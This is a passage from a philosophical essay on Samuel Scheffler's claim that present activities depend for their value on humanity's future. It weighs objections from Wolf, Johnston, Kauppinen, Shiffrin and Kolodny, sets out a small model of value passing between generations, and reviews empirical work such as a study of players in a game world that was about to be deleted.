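Wolf's most general argument concerns Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The scene is funny even though Alvy is right that everything human will end. Edmonds (2025) points out in *Thought experiment 13* that the sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years, and that knowing this isn't stopping him from writing his article. Years before Scheffler's lectures, Trisel (2004) disputed the claim that human efforts are pointless if humanity will cease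 to exist.

The problem for Scheffler is that he thinks Alvy might have had a point if the universe were going to end soon after his own death. If an early end would make homework pointless, it is not obvious why a late one does not. There are three consistent positions, which this table simplifies:

| | Does a distant end make activities pointless? | Does a near end? | Does the date matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
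| Scheffler | No | Yes, many of them | Yes |
| Wolf | No | No, or only a few | Mostly not |
| Alvy | Yes | Yes | No |

Scheffler therefore has to explain why it matters when humanity ends. He thinks the scene is funny partly because of a nagging sense that perhaps the distant end should trouble people. His only explanation for their calm is a guess that they cannot fit billions of years into everyday judgments of importance, and he says he is open to suggestions of a reason for being calm.

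His explanation works less well for shorter periods. Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, writes that discovering humanity will end in 3,000 years would not affect his motivation. People can grasp a period of that length, and historians and archaeologists routinely work with longer ones. If most people would be as calm as Kauppinen about an end in 3,000 years, an inability to think about it cannot be the reason.

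Kauppinen offers a better explanation, which gives Scheffler the kind of reason he was looking for. Kauppinen argues that each activity has a meaning horizon, a number of future generations beyond which further generations make no difference to the activity's significance. Cancer research might have more point if it benefits ten generations rather than one, but no more point if it benefits 101 rather than 100. The horizon differs between activities, and Kauppinen thinks it plausible that it is always finite. A distant end of humanity is then harmless because it lies beyond the horizon of everything people are doing now, while an end in eighty years falls well within the horizon of cancer research.

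Kauppinen is asking how much a cancer researcher's work contributes to the significance of the researcher's own life. That contribution could stop growing long before the number of patients does, even if patients in the 101st generation would suffer as much as patients in the first and curing them would add just as much good. Scheffler cites the philosopher James Lenman, who drew a similar distinction. Lenman argued in 2002 that, since humanity will die out anyway, it makes no difference from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later. He still thought that people have good "generation-centred" reasons to prefer a later end.

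Wolf uses Alvy to support the opposite conclusion. According to the blog's summary, she is troubled by the thought that people would react so differently to a distant end and a near one, because she thinks of people as rational. Alvy has enough time and reason to do useful homework whatever eventually happens to the universe. She thinks people facing an imminent end would likewise have time and reason to do worthwhile things, and should do them.

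Scheffler's reply to Wolf about egoism does not address this, but his lectures suggest two other responses. He could apply his standard for criticising attitudes and say that people may feel differently about near and distant ends without making any mistake. This would defend their feelings but not their beliefs. Anyone who believed that a meal with friends was worth having when humanity had billions of years left, but not when it had eighty, would still have to identify a relevant difference between the two meals. He could also point to long-term projects such as cancer research, where the date of humanity's end clearly matters because the benefits take time to arrive, but this response works only for activities of that kind. Wolf's argument still applies to Alvy's homework, because most of its benefits would come during his own lifetime.

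Someone could also use Wolf's reasoning to defend despair. If the date of humanity's end makes no difference, and an imminent end would make everything pointless, then everything is pointless already. Wolf therefore needs some reason to reject Alvy's conclusion besides her assumption that the date is mostly irrelevant.

One such reason is that the evidence for the two sides is unequal. Everyone knows of things worth doing in a world that will eventually end, such as pulling a child out of a river, but nobody has seen an activity lose its point because humanity was about to end. When the two beliefs conflict, it is reasonable to give up the belief that activities would lose their point, since it rests on a guess about an unfamiliar world.

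Alvy's argument also needs an activity that a near end would make pointless and to which the date of the end makes no difference. Most activities don't meet both conditions. A near end would make most cancer research pointless, but a distant one would not, and a meal with friends is worth having whenever humanity ends. The exceptions are projects that aim at permanence. A king who builds a monument so that people will remember him forever will fail whether humanity ends in eighty years or eighty billion. Alvy is right about him, but most people aim for something less than permanence.

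### Johnston's Ponzi objection

Mark Johnston argues that if Scheffler's view were true, Alvy would be right. In his Boston Review essay, he claims that if each generation's lives were valuable only because of the lives that came after them, human life would have the structure of a Ponzi scheme. In such a scheme, a fraudster pays early investors with money from later ones, and the scheme collapses when no new investors come forward.

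Johnston gets to this claim by strengthening Scheffler's. Scheffler says the idea that things matter is secure only if humanity has a future. Johnston doubts that mere survival would be enough. He imagines futures in which Mafia-like families fight each other across the galaxy, hungry aliens keep people as docile food, or everyone does nothing but take part in reality shows. He would find such a future as demoralising as no future at all, and in some moods more so. He therefore thinks that anyone who believes present value depends on a future should accept that it depends on a future containing what Scheffler calls "value-laden" lives, in which people engage wholeheartedly in activities they value. Danaher's essay for the IEET also understands Scheffler to mean more than survival, namely the continued existence of beings like us in roughly the kind of environment we have now.

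Johnston then argues backwards from the end of humanity. The last people will have no successors, so on this view their lives will not be value-laden. Their parents' successors will not have value-laden lives, so the parents' lives will not be value-laden either, and the same applies to every earlier generation. Johnston compares this to a remark he heard at a dinner party, where a mother announced that nobody can flourish without having children who flourish. Since the last people will have no children, her rule implies that nobody has ever flourished.

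He calls a requirement like this a "Ponzi condition", meaning one that people could satisfy only if humanity continued for ever. Even then they might not satisfy it. In an endless series of generations, each generation's lives could be valuable because the next generation's were, but the condition is equally consistent with no generation's lives being valuable.

The comparison with fraud is imperfect, because the last investors in a Ponzi scheme lose money to the earlier ones, while later generations lose nothing by giving meaning to what earlier generations did. Corvino (2022), in *Why we need future generations*, treats the meaning that future people give to present activities as their side of a reciprocal relationship with the living. But Johnston's objection requires only that value always has to come from a later generation, not that anyone is cheated.

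Johnston thinks that lives plainly have been valuable, so he concludes that people depend on the future less than Scheffler supposes. He points to the joy of eating, dancing, talking with friends, making love and telling stories. He calls this joy "self-standing" because it is a proper response to these activities whatever happens later. He also mentions the value of living together on reasonable terms and of helping people who are in distress now. (Raising children is on his list of joys too, although the infertile world would soon have none to raise.)

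Johnston's last suggestion is gratitude for what has already happened. No asteroid could change the fact that people have enjoyed music and loved each other. He thinks even the last generation might feel joyfully thankful for this, as some dying people do. The horror of their situation would probably mute the feeling, but he thinks gratitude would still be fitting. He says it would be "a terrible mistake" to let the thought of humanity's eventual end demoralise us.

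### A model of dependence between generations

How much does each generation have to depend on the next for Johnston's argument to work? A small model can answer this. It is this reference's own and not Johnston's. Give each generation a value between 0 and 1, where 1 is the full value that its lives could have. A fraction *r* of that value depends on the value of the next generation, and the rest comes from things like Johnston's self-standing joys:

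value of a generation = (1 − *r*) + *r* × (value of the next generation)

The last generation has nobody after it, so its value is 1 − *r*. The generation *k* generations before the last has a value of 1 − *r*^(*k*+1). If *r* is 0.5, the last generation has a value of 0.5, the one before it 0.75, and the one before that 0.875. If *r* is 1, every generation has a value of zero, which is Johnston's result.

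In a different version, half of a generation's value depends on whether the next generation exists, however good or bad its lives are, so only the last generation loses anything.

| Type of dependence | Last generation | One earlier | Two earlier | Ten earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the next generation's value, *r* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9995 |
| On the next generation's value, *r* = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.686 |
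| On the next generation's value, *r* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on the next generation's existence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Johnston's argument succeeds only if the dependence is complete. Even when *r* is 0.9, people who live twenty-one generations before the end (a little over 600 years, at thirty years to a generation) have about 90 percent of the full value. If humanity lasted for millions of years, nearly everyone would lose almost nothing.

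Scheffler has to accept that *r* is less than 1, because he exempts relief from severe pain. He comes closest to complete dependence when he claims that the very idea of things mattering depends on humanity's future. Johnston's objection is a good reason to give up that claim, but it does not refute the more modest claim that many activities depend on a future. Johnston's self-standing joys belong to 1 − *r*, the share of value that does not depend on a future, and someone could accept all of them and still think *r* is quite large. If *r* were 0.9, the last generation would lose nine-tenths of the value of its lives. Wolf would reject so high a figure, but she would have to argue from what people actually value, because the threat of a regress does not rule it out.

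The model also offers a solution to the Alvy Singer problem. With any *r* between 0 and 1, a near end takes away much more value than a distant one, regardless of what people can imagine. The model is crude because it assigns one value to a whole generation and uses the same *r* for everyone, although a cancer researcher's *r* would be high and that of someone who mostly enjoys long dinners would be low.

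### Making a difference to later people

Making the value of people's lives depend only on the next generation's existence stops the regress. But if the dependence were complete, the last generation's lives would have no value, and yet their mere existence would give their parents' lives full value. Johnston says he finds it hard to see how anyone could comfortably hold this position.

Kauppinen tries to avoid both problems. He agrees with Johnston that mere survival is not enough, but he denies that later generations have to flourish. He thinks that to flourish, people need a realistic prospect of making a positive difference to the generations within their meaning horizon. They can do this by benefiting later people, leaving them something to appreciate, or keeping a tradition going for them. Nobody has to do this alone, so a forgotten musician may still have helped pass on the practice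 of making music. Failed research can count too, provided it might well have succeeded.

Kauppinen supports this with a thought experiment he calls a Reset Event. A natural catastrophe permanently destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, who are raised by friendly animals. Their descendants may eventually develop sciences and arts and live flourishing lives, but nothing anyone did before the catastrophe will have influenced them. Kauppinen thinks this prospect would justify about as much demoralisation as doomsday would. If he is right, the flourishing of later people is not enough to make losing heart a mistake.

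On this view there is no regress, because people can benefit from help even if their lives are going badly. A doctor in the second-to-last generation could cure younger patients who have little to look forward to, and her work would have some point whether or not they flourished. Earlier generations could help more people for longer. In the model, suppose that half of a generation's value depends on making a difference, and that the horizon is four generations, each counting equally. Starting from the last generation, the values are then 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, and they stay at 1 for all earlier generations.

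Kauppinen thinks that the lives of the last generation might be quite meaningless, because they would focus on short-term pleasures and immediate relationships. He also finds something shallow and even desperate in Johnston's advice to rely on present joys. He compares it to what Tolstoy called the Epicurean response to human finitude, which Tolstoy described as licking the honey while one can.

But Kauppinen admits that the last people could still make a difference to each other, and he leaves open why a difference has to outlast the person who makes it. One of the last doctors might save hundreds of lives. If curing a patient in the next generation helps to make a doctor's life meaningful, it is hard to see why curing one in her own would not. Kauppinen suggests that a lasting difference may matter because it lets people go beyond the limits of a single life or makes the story of their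 lives more successful. These are reasons to want a lasting effect, but they do not show that the doctor's life would be meaningless without one, so Wolf's view of the last generation is more convincing than Kauppinen's.

### Grief without a mistake

If Wolf and Johnston are right, people in an infertile world would be mistaken to think that nothing was worth doing. They might still be right to grieve. Timmerman argues that it could be appropriate to lament the end of humanity even if it made nobody's life worse overall.

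Timmerman imagines strong evidence that intelligent beings will appear on a distant planet in 2030 and live good lives there for hundreds of millions of years. Then astronomers discover that a black hole will destroy the planet just before life can begin. Nobody is worse off, because the beings never exist, but he thinks it would be callous to feel nothing. He concludes that people can have reason to be sorry when the world turns out to contain much less good than they had justifiably expected. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues for a more personal reason, that people should abhor humanity's end because they are attached to humanity, and not because they want to contribute to its future. Either reason could justify deep sorrow without implying that a meal, a proof or a friendship had lost its value.

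Timmerman thinks people could also grieve on their own behalf. In another of his examples, a family spends years studying art to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, and the museum burns down the night before their visit. They go on bicycle tours and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had otherwise. They are still right to regret missing the paintings. Timmerman thinks people in the infertile world who had planned their lives around having children could likewise be right to mourn that life, yet find other projects that made their lives just as good overall.

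The example of the family in Paris shows that people can regret losing one good and still fully value another. It gives less support to Timmerman's claim that substitutes could make up for the whole loss, because a spoiled holiday is a small loss compared with losing the chance to have children, and the family found substitutes within a day. Timmerman notes that infertility would affect teachers, paediatricians and children's entertainers as well as would-be parents. A paediatrician could retrain to look after old people and would have plenty of patients, but she might never care about the new work as much as she had cared about treating children.

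## What has to continue: valued things, valuing itself, or other people?

Someone who grieves over the end of humanity may be mourning particular things she cares about, such as a language or a style of music. She may be dismayed that nobody will ever care about anything again. Or she may just want people to exist. Who could make up for the loss depends on which of these troubles her. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, contrasts the first two in "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", her comment on Scheffler's lectures.

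### Conservatism about value

Scheffler thinks that people who value something almost always want it to last. He sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between the two attitudes, and he calls this the conservative side of valuing, in a non-political sense. People can't look after what they value once they die, so they write wills, which seem to let them go on protecting it, and join traditions, which usually have far more resources for protecting it than one person has. Neither strategy would work after doomsday.

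Shiffrin broadly accepts the afterlife conjecture, according to the blog entry *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), by the blogger who also summarised Wolf's essay. She doubts that a simple form of conservatism can explain it, because some valuable things need to end, including people's own lives.

Scheffler could answer that a music lover wants tonight's performance to end but wants orchestras to keep playing the piece. This answer works for symphonies, but it doesn't explain how people value lives. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Scheffler argues in his third lecture that people think of a life as having a beginning, a middle and an end, and that love, work and humour are valuable to them because of their place in such lives. So by his own account, people deeply value a life that has to end.

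Shiffrin considers refining the idea, since preserving a thing's value may not always mean making it last longer, and people's values may change over time without disaster. Giving up old values for new ones can be hard, but according to the blog's summary, she does not think this explains despair over doomsday. She finds it dispiriting that valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". The general human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing" would disappear with them.

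### A song tradition that dies out

Suppose the people of a fishing town have sung the same funeral songs for four hundred years, and the last singer dies in 2085. In one version, the young people learned the old songs and understood why their grandparents loved them, but preferred to write their own. In a second version, a spiteful governor banned the songs, and by the time his successor lifted the ban nobody could remember them, though people in the town still make other music. In a third version, humanity is infertile and the last singer is also the last human.

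A strict conservative would count the same loss in the first two versions, because the town loses its funeral songs in both. Yet most people would find the first much easier to accept. Shiffrin can explain why, since the young people gave up the songs because they had found something else worth singing, whereas the governor had no good reason for his ban.

A looser form of conservatism could also explain some of the difference. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, the philosopher Cholbi (2015) suggests that Scheffler's conservative may hope only that later people have values descended from ours. A grandmother with this hope would be satisfied if the children's new songs kept some of the old harmonies. But a grandmother could be glad that the children sing even if their music owes nothing to hers, which fits Shiffrin's view better.

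The governor's ban also shows that Shiffrin offers two explanations of despair. Under the ban, the songs end for a bad reason, but valuing continues. The townspeople would be angry and bereaved, but they would probably still think that many things were worth doing. A bad ending alone therefore does not seem to produce the general despair that Scheffler predicts. In the infertile version, the songs end for no good reason and valuing ends too, so that version cannot show which of the two causes the despair.

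We can separate them by imagining that valuing ends for a good reason. Cholbi describes a suitable case, though for another purpose. Environmental damage is so severe that anyone born later would have a life barely worth living. He thinks few people would want to create future generations to keep their values going, however badly those generations lived. If everyone therefore agreed to have no more children, valuing would end because people cared about the children they might have had.

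These people would probably find humanity's end less bewildering than the victims of an asteroid would, and they might even be proud of their decision. But the singer would still have no apprentices, and a cancer researcher's cure would still come too late to help anyone. The reason for an ending can affect how well people come to terms with it without changing what their work can achieve. So Shiffrin's point about bad reasons helps explain despair, but whether anyone will be left to value things bears more directly on the dependence thesis.

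### Scheffler's reply

Cholbi says in a footnote that Scheffler, in his reply to Shiffrin, "seems to backtrack" on how fundamental conservatism is to people's reactions to extinction. Cholbi says the same about two other claims, that people care about more than experiences and that they want more than the best total outcome. The footnote does not give Scheffler's reasons.

Such a retreat would weaken the dependence thesis only a little. Cholbi argues that people could lack all three attitudes and still have as much reason to hope that humanity survives. They might sympathise with the last generation, who would watch their projects fail and their friends die. This sympathy is a good explanation of why someone would dread the end, but it does not explain why a historian living now should lose confidence in her research, since she can pity the last generation and still think her book worth finishing.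 To defend the dependence thesis, Scheffler has to connect the book itself with humanity's future, and he can try to do so without claiming that everyone who values something wants it to last.

In his lectures, Scheffler already allows for values to change. In a footnote, he asks whether what matters is the survival of human beings, of persons of any species, or of people who share our values. He believes most people hope later generations will share their most important values. He also thinks humanity's survival matters to them even though they know its values will change in ways they cannot foresee and would sometimes dislike. He and Shiffrin are close on this point.

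Scheffler would accept only so much change. Berel Dov Lerner (2015), reviewing the book for Philosophy in Review, quotes his concession that matters might be different if our successors' values were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". Lerner takes this to mean that later people must have at least some cultural similarity to us. That goes further than the quotation, because a culture can be completely unfamiliar without being depraved. But the concession implies that valuing alone is not enough, since depraved people value things too. If Shiffrin means good reasons when she speaks of acting on reasons as well as valuing, she may already have excluded such people.

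### A different species, and a false past

The second half of Shiffrin's comment is about what kind of history people want to belong to. According to the blog's summary, she imagines that a different species came after human beings, and that its members were rational, had values, and "appreciated what we valued and why". Shiffrin finds this prospect less troubling than doomsday, although every human being would be gone. In the fishing town, nobody would sing at funerals any more, but the newcomers would understand what the songs were for and why people found them beautiful.

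Scheffler also expects some consolation from a species of nonhuman persons. How much would depend on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubts that people would think their arrival as good as human survival, partly because people could not easily picture themselves as still having a place in such a world. Shiffrin calls the prospect less troubling, not equally good, so she and Scheffler may differ only in how much consolation they would find in it.

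She then compares losing the future with losing the past. People are not troubled that nobody valued anything before human beings existed, but they are troubled by the thought that nobody will after human beings are gone. Suppose they discovered that aliens had created humanity very recently and planted false evidence of a long history. Shiffrin thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as discovering that humanity had no future. If people mainly wanted to belong to a long history, the two discoveries should be about equally bad.

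The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the deceived townspeople keep everything they thought they had inherited. Their songs would sound just as good even if their ancestors had never sung them. But people who lose the future lose what they were working towards, so the example may show only that people's projects are directed at the future. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a last generation could feel part of human history just by looking back.

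A critic could call this asymmetry irrational. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that people should not mind being dead, since they do not mind the time before they were born, and someone might extend his argument to humanity. Niko Kolodny, the Berkeley philosopher who edited the book, discusses Lucretius in his comment, "That I Should Die and Others Live". According to the blog entry *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), he points out that a general principle of this sort has the strange result that people should not fear a bad future if it resembles a bad past. Someone who no longer minds last year's toothache would then have no reason to dread the next one. Kolodny is writing about personal death, but his point also helps to defend Shiffrin's asymmetry.

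### Kolodny's choice

Kolodny's title echoes a conclusion that Scheffler draws from all three lectures. The book's description on New York University's law school site summarizes it as the need for us to die and for others to live. Kolodny's comment is mostly about the need for us to die. In his introduction to the book, which Peter Stone quotes in his Metapsychology review, Kolodny presents the lectures as an early step in an inquiry.

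His main contribution on the second half is a version of the choice between an earlier death and a longer life that rules out loneliness as a motive for choosing the earlier death. Scheffler credits him with it in a footnote.

Other motives remain, however. Suppose you could die at sixty while humanity survives, or live to ninety in ordinary company. If you chose the longer life, everyone else alive when you turned ninety would die with you, including small children. You might give up thirty years to save those people even if you did not care whether anyone was born after them. You might also expect to lose heart during the extra thirty years. Changing the longer life further removes these motives one at a time:

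| What happens if you choose the longer life | Could you refuse it to avoid being alone? | To save living people from an early death? | To avoid losing heart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are the only human being left (Scheffler) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You have company, but everyone dies when you do (Kolodny) | No | Yes | Yes |
| No more children are born, but everyone lives a full life | No | No | Yes |
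| The same, but everyone takes Scheffler's drug and expects a long human future | No | No | No |

Someone who would still choose to die at sixty in the last version probably wants humanity to continue for its own sake. But she might instead accept the evaluative thesis and want humanity to continue so that her work really is valuable, whatever she believed after taking the drug. Even in this version, her choice doesn't show which motive she has.

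Kolodny's choice is therefore little evidence of whether the value of people's activities depends on humanity's survival. A cellist might die early for humanity's sake while believing that her playing would be worth just as much if humanity died out. Another cellist might take the extra thirty years and find that she no longer cared about music. The value of her playing depended on humanity's survival, even though she would not give up years of life for it.

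The choice does bear on how selfish people are. According to the blog's summary, Kolodny thinks people are motivated to put humanity's survival above their own, in a special sense. Given the opportunity, they would sincerely see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival, and would not need a special argument to persuade them. He needs some such definition because people's ordinary behaviour suggests the opposite. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, starts from the observation that people seem to value future generations very little compared with present ones. Kolodny's definition allows for this behaviour, because people can see a strong reason to do something and still not do it.

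The blogger presents Kolodny's claim as a disagreement with Scheffler, but Scheffler also says that in some contexts people would be more motivated to save humanity than to save themselves. Kolodny adds that the concern may ultimately be egoistic, and Wolf and Frankfurt suspect the same.

### How far the four commentators agree

All four commentators criticise Scheffler, but not all of them deny that much depends on humanity's future. Lerner says that several of them question his prediction of lasting despair. This describes Wolf well, and Frankfurt to some extent, but Shiffrin and Kolodny mainly criticise him on other points.

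| Commentator | Position on dependence | Main disagreement with Scheffler |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Much less depends on a future than Scheffler supposes | Things people value for their own sake would still matter |
| Wolf | Confidence in a future matters enormously, but much would stay worthwhile without it | Lasting despair would not be justified |
| Shiffrin | Broadly accepts the afterlife conjecture | Simple conservatism does not explain why people would despair |
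| Kolodny | Mostly discusses other matters | Scheffler is wrong about the fear of death, immortality and the limits of egoism |

Only Frankfurt comes close to denying that much depends on humanity's future. Wolf accepts a good deal of psychological dependence. Shiffrin's comment supports Scheffler's prediction that people would despair, but she can agree with that prediction without accepting his strongest claims about value. Kolodny writes mainly about death and immortality, so he should not be counted as supporting or opposing the dependence thesis.

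### What a successor would have to be like

If particular valued things have to continue, successors in the fishing town would have to sing the funeral songs and care about singing them well, but they would not have to be human. Scheffler says that if shared values were all that mattered, "Nonhuman persons with our values might do just as well", and human beings without those values would not help. Human successors would also find this condition hard to meet, since no generation keeps everything its parents cared about.

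Humanity itself may be one of the things people want to preserve. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers regard humanity as an appropriate object of conservative valuing. On that view, a wiser and kinder species would not restore what people had lost, just as a finer cathedral does not restore the one that burned down. The new species could still be very good in other ways.

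If valuing has to continue, successors must care about things and act for reasons. A machine playing recordings of the funeral songs in an empty church would not be enough, and AI heirs would qualify only if they could value things themselves. Any rational species with values would meet the weaker form of this requirement, even if it had never heard of human beings. The stronger form also requires successors to understand what people valued and why, as Shiffrin's imagined species does. Neither form requires successors to keep singing the songs. Kauppinen's Reset Event, in which later people flourish without inheriting anything, suggests that many people would want the stronger form.

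Successors might not have to be mortal. Scheffler argues in his third lecture that living forever would undermine people's values because, according to the blog's summary, a valuable life needs stages, some risk of loss or injury, and limited time. Kolodny answers that an endless life could have endless stages, that immortals could still suffer losses, and that things other than time could be scarce. Lerner adds an example from Kolodny's comment, that immortals would still have deadlines and one who missed a unique opportunity could regret it forever. Kolodny thinks Scheffler has shown at most that immortals might not have human values. If so, they could continue the practice of valuing, but people who wanted their own values to last would have less reason to rely on them.

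If other people have to continue, the grandchildren in the fishing town qualify no matter what they sing, provided that their values are not depraved. Nonhuman successors would meet this requirement less easily, since Scheffler doubts that people could imagine themselves at home among them. The same person may also want different successors for different things. An old singer may want apprentices who will keep the funeral songs exactly as they are, and want grandchildren whether or not they sing.

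## How do people act when a shared future is ending?

The afterlife conjecture is partly a prediction about behaviour, but no study appears to have tested it directly, even in 2025 or 2026. Researchers can't make people believe that humanity is ending, and it would be cruel to try. They have instead studied how people respond to brief reminders of extinction, what people think about it, and how they act when something smaller than humanity ends.

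### *The Children of Men* as evidence

Scheffler draws much of his picture from P. D. James's novel, in which humans have become infertile and most of the world has fallen into anarchy. Britain has avoided this under an authoritarian government that promises people freedom from fear, want and boredom, and finds freedom from boredom the hardest to provide. The narrator, Oxford don Theo Faron, says that despair spread like a disease, with lassitude, minor infections and a constant headache. He says it spared only people who had no imagination or were so egotistical that no outside catastrophe could affect them.

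Yet Faron tells part of the story in a diary, which he begins long after the last birth and which few people will be left to read. The diary seems to be one of his ways of fighting the general apathy.

A novel can help readers imagine a reaction in detail, and those who find it believable may learn how they expect they would react. But it cannot show how common that reaction would be. James needed a demoralised country for her plot, in which a small group protects a woman who has unexpectedly become pregnant. A less dramatic novel, in which the last generation took up choral singing, might have been no less accurate.

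Hiller doubts that the missing future explains the breakdown even within the story. People in the novel hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, and the hoarding damages society. He adds that in Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film version, the factions go on fighting even after a child is born at the end. The film is weak evidence, since one baby doesn't guarantee humanity a future, but the hoarding is a stronger objection. Scheffler imagined caregiver robots to rule out self-interest as the cause of despair. James's characters have no such robots, so her novel doesn't depict the case he needs.

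Hiller also argues that the novel could not show that future strangers matter more to people than their own survival. He imagines a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. She could survive losing the apples, but she would die if she then lost the oranges too. That doesn't make the oranges more valuable, because the same would happen if she lost the oranges first and then the apples. Likewise, James's characters are already mortal when they lose humanity's future, so their despair is a response to both losses together.

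A fairer comparison would include a world where people now alive lived indefinitely but had no successors. Hiller suspects that many people would choose that world over the present one, though he calls this an armchair conjecture and asks for empirical work. His argument does not refute the dependence thesis, because the thesis is about what mortal people would lose if humanity ended.

### People who expect the end of the world

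Matthew Billet, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, led a survey of more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. According to Columbia Gorge News, nearly a third of the 1,409 American respondents said they believed the world would end within their lifetime. Presumably most of them still go to work and make plans, so they may not provide a natural experiment in how people act when a shared future is ending.

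This counts against Scheffler less than it seems to. The survey also found that people differ over what would cause the end and whether to fear or welcome it. Someone who expects God to replace this world with a better one has not lost confidence in the future. Others may not mean what they say. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2024) recalls an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said that the end was near, and 8 percent named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. It concludes that they didn't really believe this, based on the impression, which it didn't measure, that few of them took out large loans expecting never to repay them.

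Religious belief seems to affect how people receive such predictions. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, reports five studies. In two of them, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting humanity's end than people without that belief. This gives some support to Scheffler's decision to focus on people who do not expect to survive death. But in the other three studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's works, made believers more resistant to evidence of this kind. All five studies examine how people react to a prediction, not how they would live if they accepted it.

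*Apocalypse Now* (Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Participants watched an apocalyptic, a destructive or a neutral video, and some also received a reminder of their own mortality. The experiment was based on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with such reminders by defending their culture's worldview, because a lasting culture offers them a kind of immortality. Participants who saw the apocalyptic video and thought about their own deaths had death most readily in mind, but they defended their worldview less.

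The result fits Scheffler's account of traditions, since a culture about to disappear cannot carry anyone's values into the future. But watching a video about extinction does not convince people that extinction is coming. Some classic findings on worldview defence have also failed to replicate, so a single experiment using this measure needs repeating. And a participant who defends her culture less may still care about her work, her friends and even her culture.

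### Players in a world about to disappear

The most detailed record of behaviour comes from a computer game. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyses about 275 million recorded actions by 81,174 players in a trial of ArcheAge, an online fantasy game in which players fight, trade, farm and build houses in a shared world. The Korean company XLGames ran the trial for about eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then deleted every character and possession.

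The researchers found no general breakdown in players' behavior as the end approached. Spending stayed fairly steady, although they had expected players to spend more of their money once it was about to become worthless. Attacks on players of the same race, which the game counts as murder, became more common relative to permitted combat in the last third of the trial, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. Chat in the group channels grew no gloomier, and in one channel it became happier.

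The researchers then compared the last day of each of the 22,945 people who had played on at least five days with that player's earlier days. About four in ten did something much more or much less often than usual. Among those who stayed until the end, the actions most likely to drop sharply included raising a character's level, changing its abilities, and accepting and completing quests. These players sent more messages, exchanged and made more items, and formed more parties, the game's small temporary teams. Kang and colleagues infer that people usually develop their characters for later results and not because they enjoy the process.

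Goal-directed activities declined, as Scheffler would expect, while people still sought company and made things, as Wolf and Frankfurt would expect. But players who quit early, while others kept playing, also stopped raising levels and completing quests. A player who is leaving has no further use for a stronger character, whether or not the game continues. This effort is more like studying for a promotion than looking for a cure for cancer, because the player herself would have benefited. The decline is therefore weak evidence about long-term projects, which benefit people who come later.

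The differences between the two groups are more informative. Killing other players was among the sharpest increases only for those who quit early, and forming parties only for those who stayed. This suggests a shared ending can bring people together, although Kang and colleagues point out that those who stayed may simply have been more attached to the game. Those who stayed also organised fewer expeditions, which are the game's longer-lasting groups, and this decline was not among the sharpest for early quitters. This is a small piece of evidence for Scheffler's view that people lose interest in building institutions when nobody will be there to belong to them.

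The study's title comes from a saying that the researchers attribute to Martin Luther, that he would still plant his apple tree if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow. They conclude that people do not behave this way. However, ArcheAge's players could plant trees, and tree planting is not among the ten actions most likely to drop on the last day.

The players themselves survived. They still had jobs, families and other games, and XLGames held another trial before releasing ArcheAge. The players probably also knew from the start that their characters would not last, since the company had already run three such trials. In that respect they resemble a generation that has always known it will be the last, yet they spent weeks improving their characters. Scheffler could fairly reply that games need no future because so little is at stake in them, but then he could not use the players'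 loss of interest on the last day as evidence for his conjecture.

### When people expect less time

In 1999, the Stanford psychologist Laura Carstensen published a theory with Derek Isaacowitz and Susan Charles about how people's goals change as they expect to have less time. As the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* summarises it, people approaching the end of their lives care less about acquiring knowledge and meeting new people, and more about emotional comfort and familiar relationships. A study in Hong Kong found the same shift in a community of mixed ages before Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. Most of the residents were not close to death, so the approaching end of a political era may have been enough to cause the shift.

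Wolf expects the activities that people kept to survive in an infertile world, and Scheffler also thinks friendship would keep much of its importance. The declining interest in knowledge fits Frankfurt's view less well. A mathematician who loves prime numbers for their own sake might still study them less to spend more time with her brother. But people acquire much of their knowledge because it may be useful to them later, so it makes sense that they might acquire less as time runs out. The theory doesn't show that they stop valuing understanding itself.

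Dying people also normally expect others to survive them. An old woman who spends her last year with her grandchildren may take comfort in knowing they will live on, a comfort the infertility scenario takes away. The people of Hong Kong and their children expected to survive the handover. Even the John Templeton Foundation's essay, which is sympathetic to Scheffler, warns that being the last generation of a political community is different from being the last of a species.

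If Scheffler is right, humanity's end should affect people's plans more than their own deaths do. In one experiment, some participants wrote about their own deaths and others about a painful dental procedure. They then chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, and those who had written about death were more willing to wait. The effect did not appear when other researchers repeated the experiment in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*. Thinking about their own deaths therefore may not change how patient people are, as one would expect if they can accept their mortality and still plan ahead.

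*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, distinguishes the risk that an individual will die from the risk that humanity will. People cannot protect themselves individually against the second risk, so becoming aware of it should make them more impatient. They would then be less willing to invest in preventing extinction, which would make it more likely. Someone who fears only her own death can leave her savings to her children, but nobody could inherit them if humanity ended too. This supports Scheffler's claim that the prospect of extinction would affect behaviour differently from the prospect of one's own death. But impatience is a milder reaction than he predicts, because an impatient person may still be sure that her activities are worthwhile.

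### Judgments about human extinction

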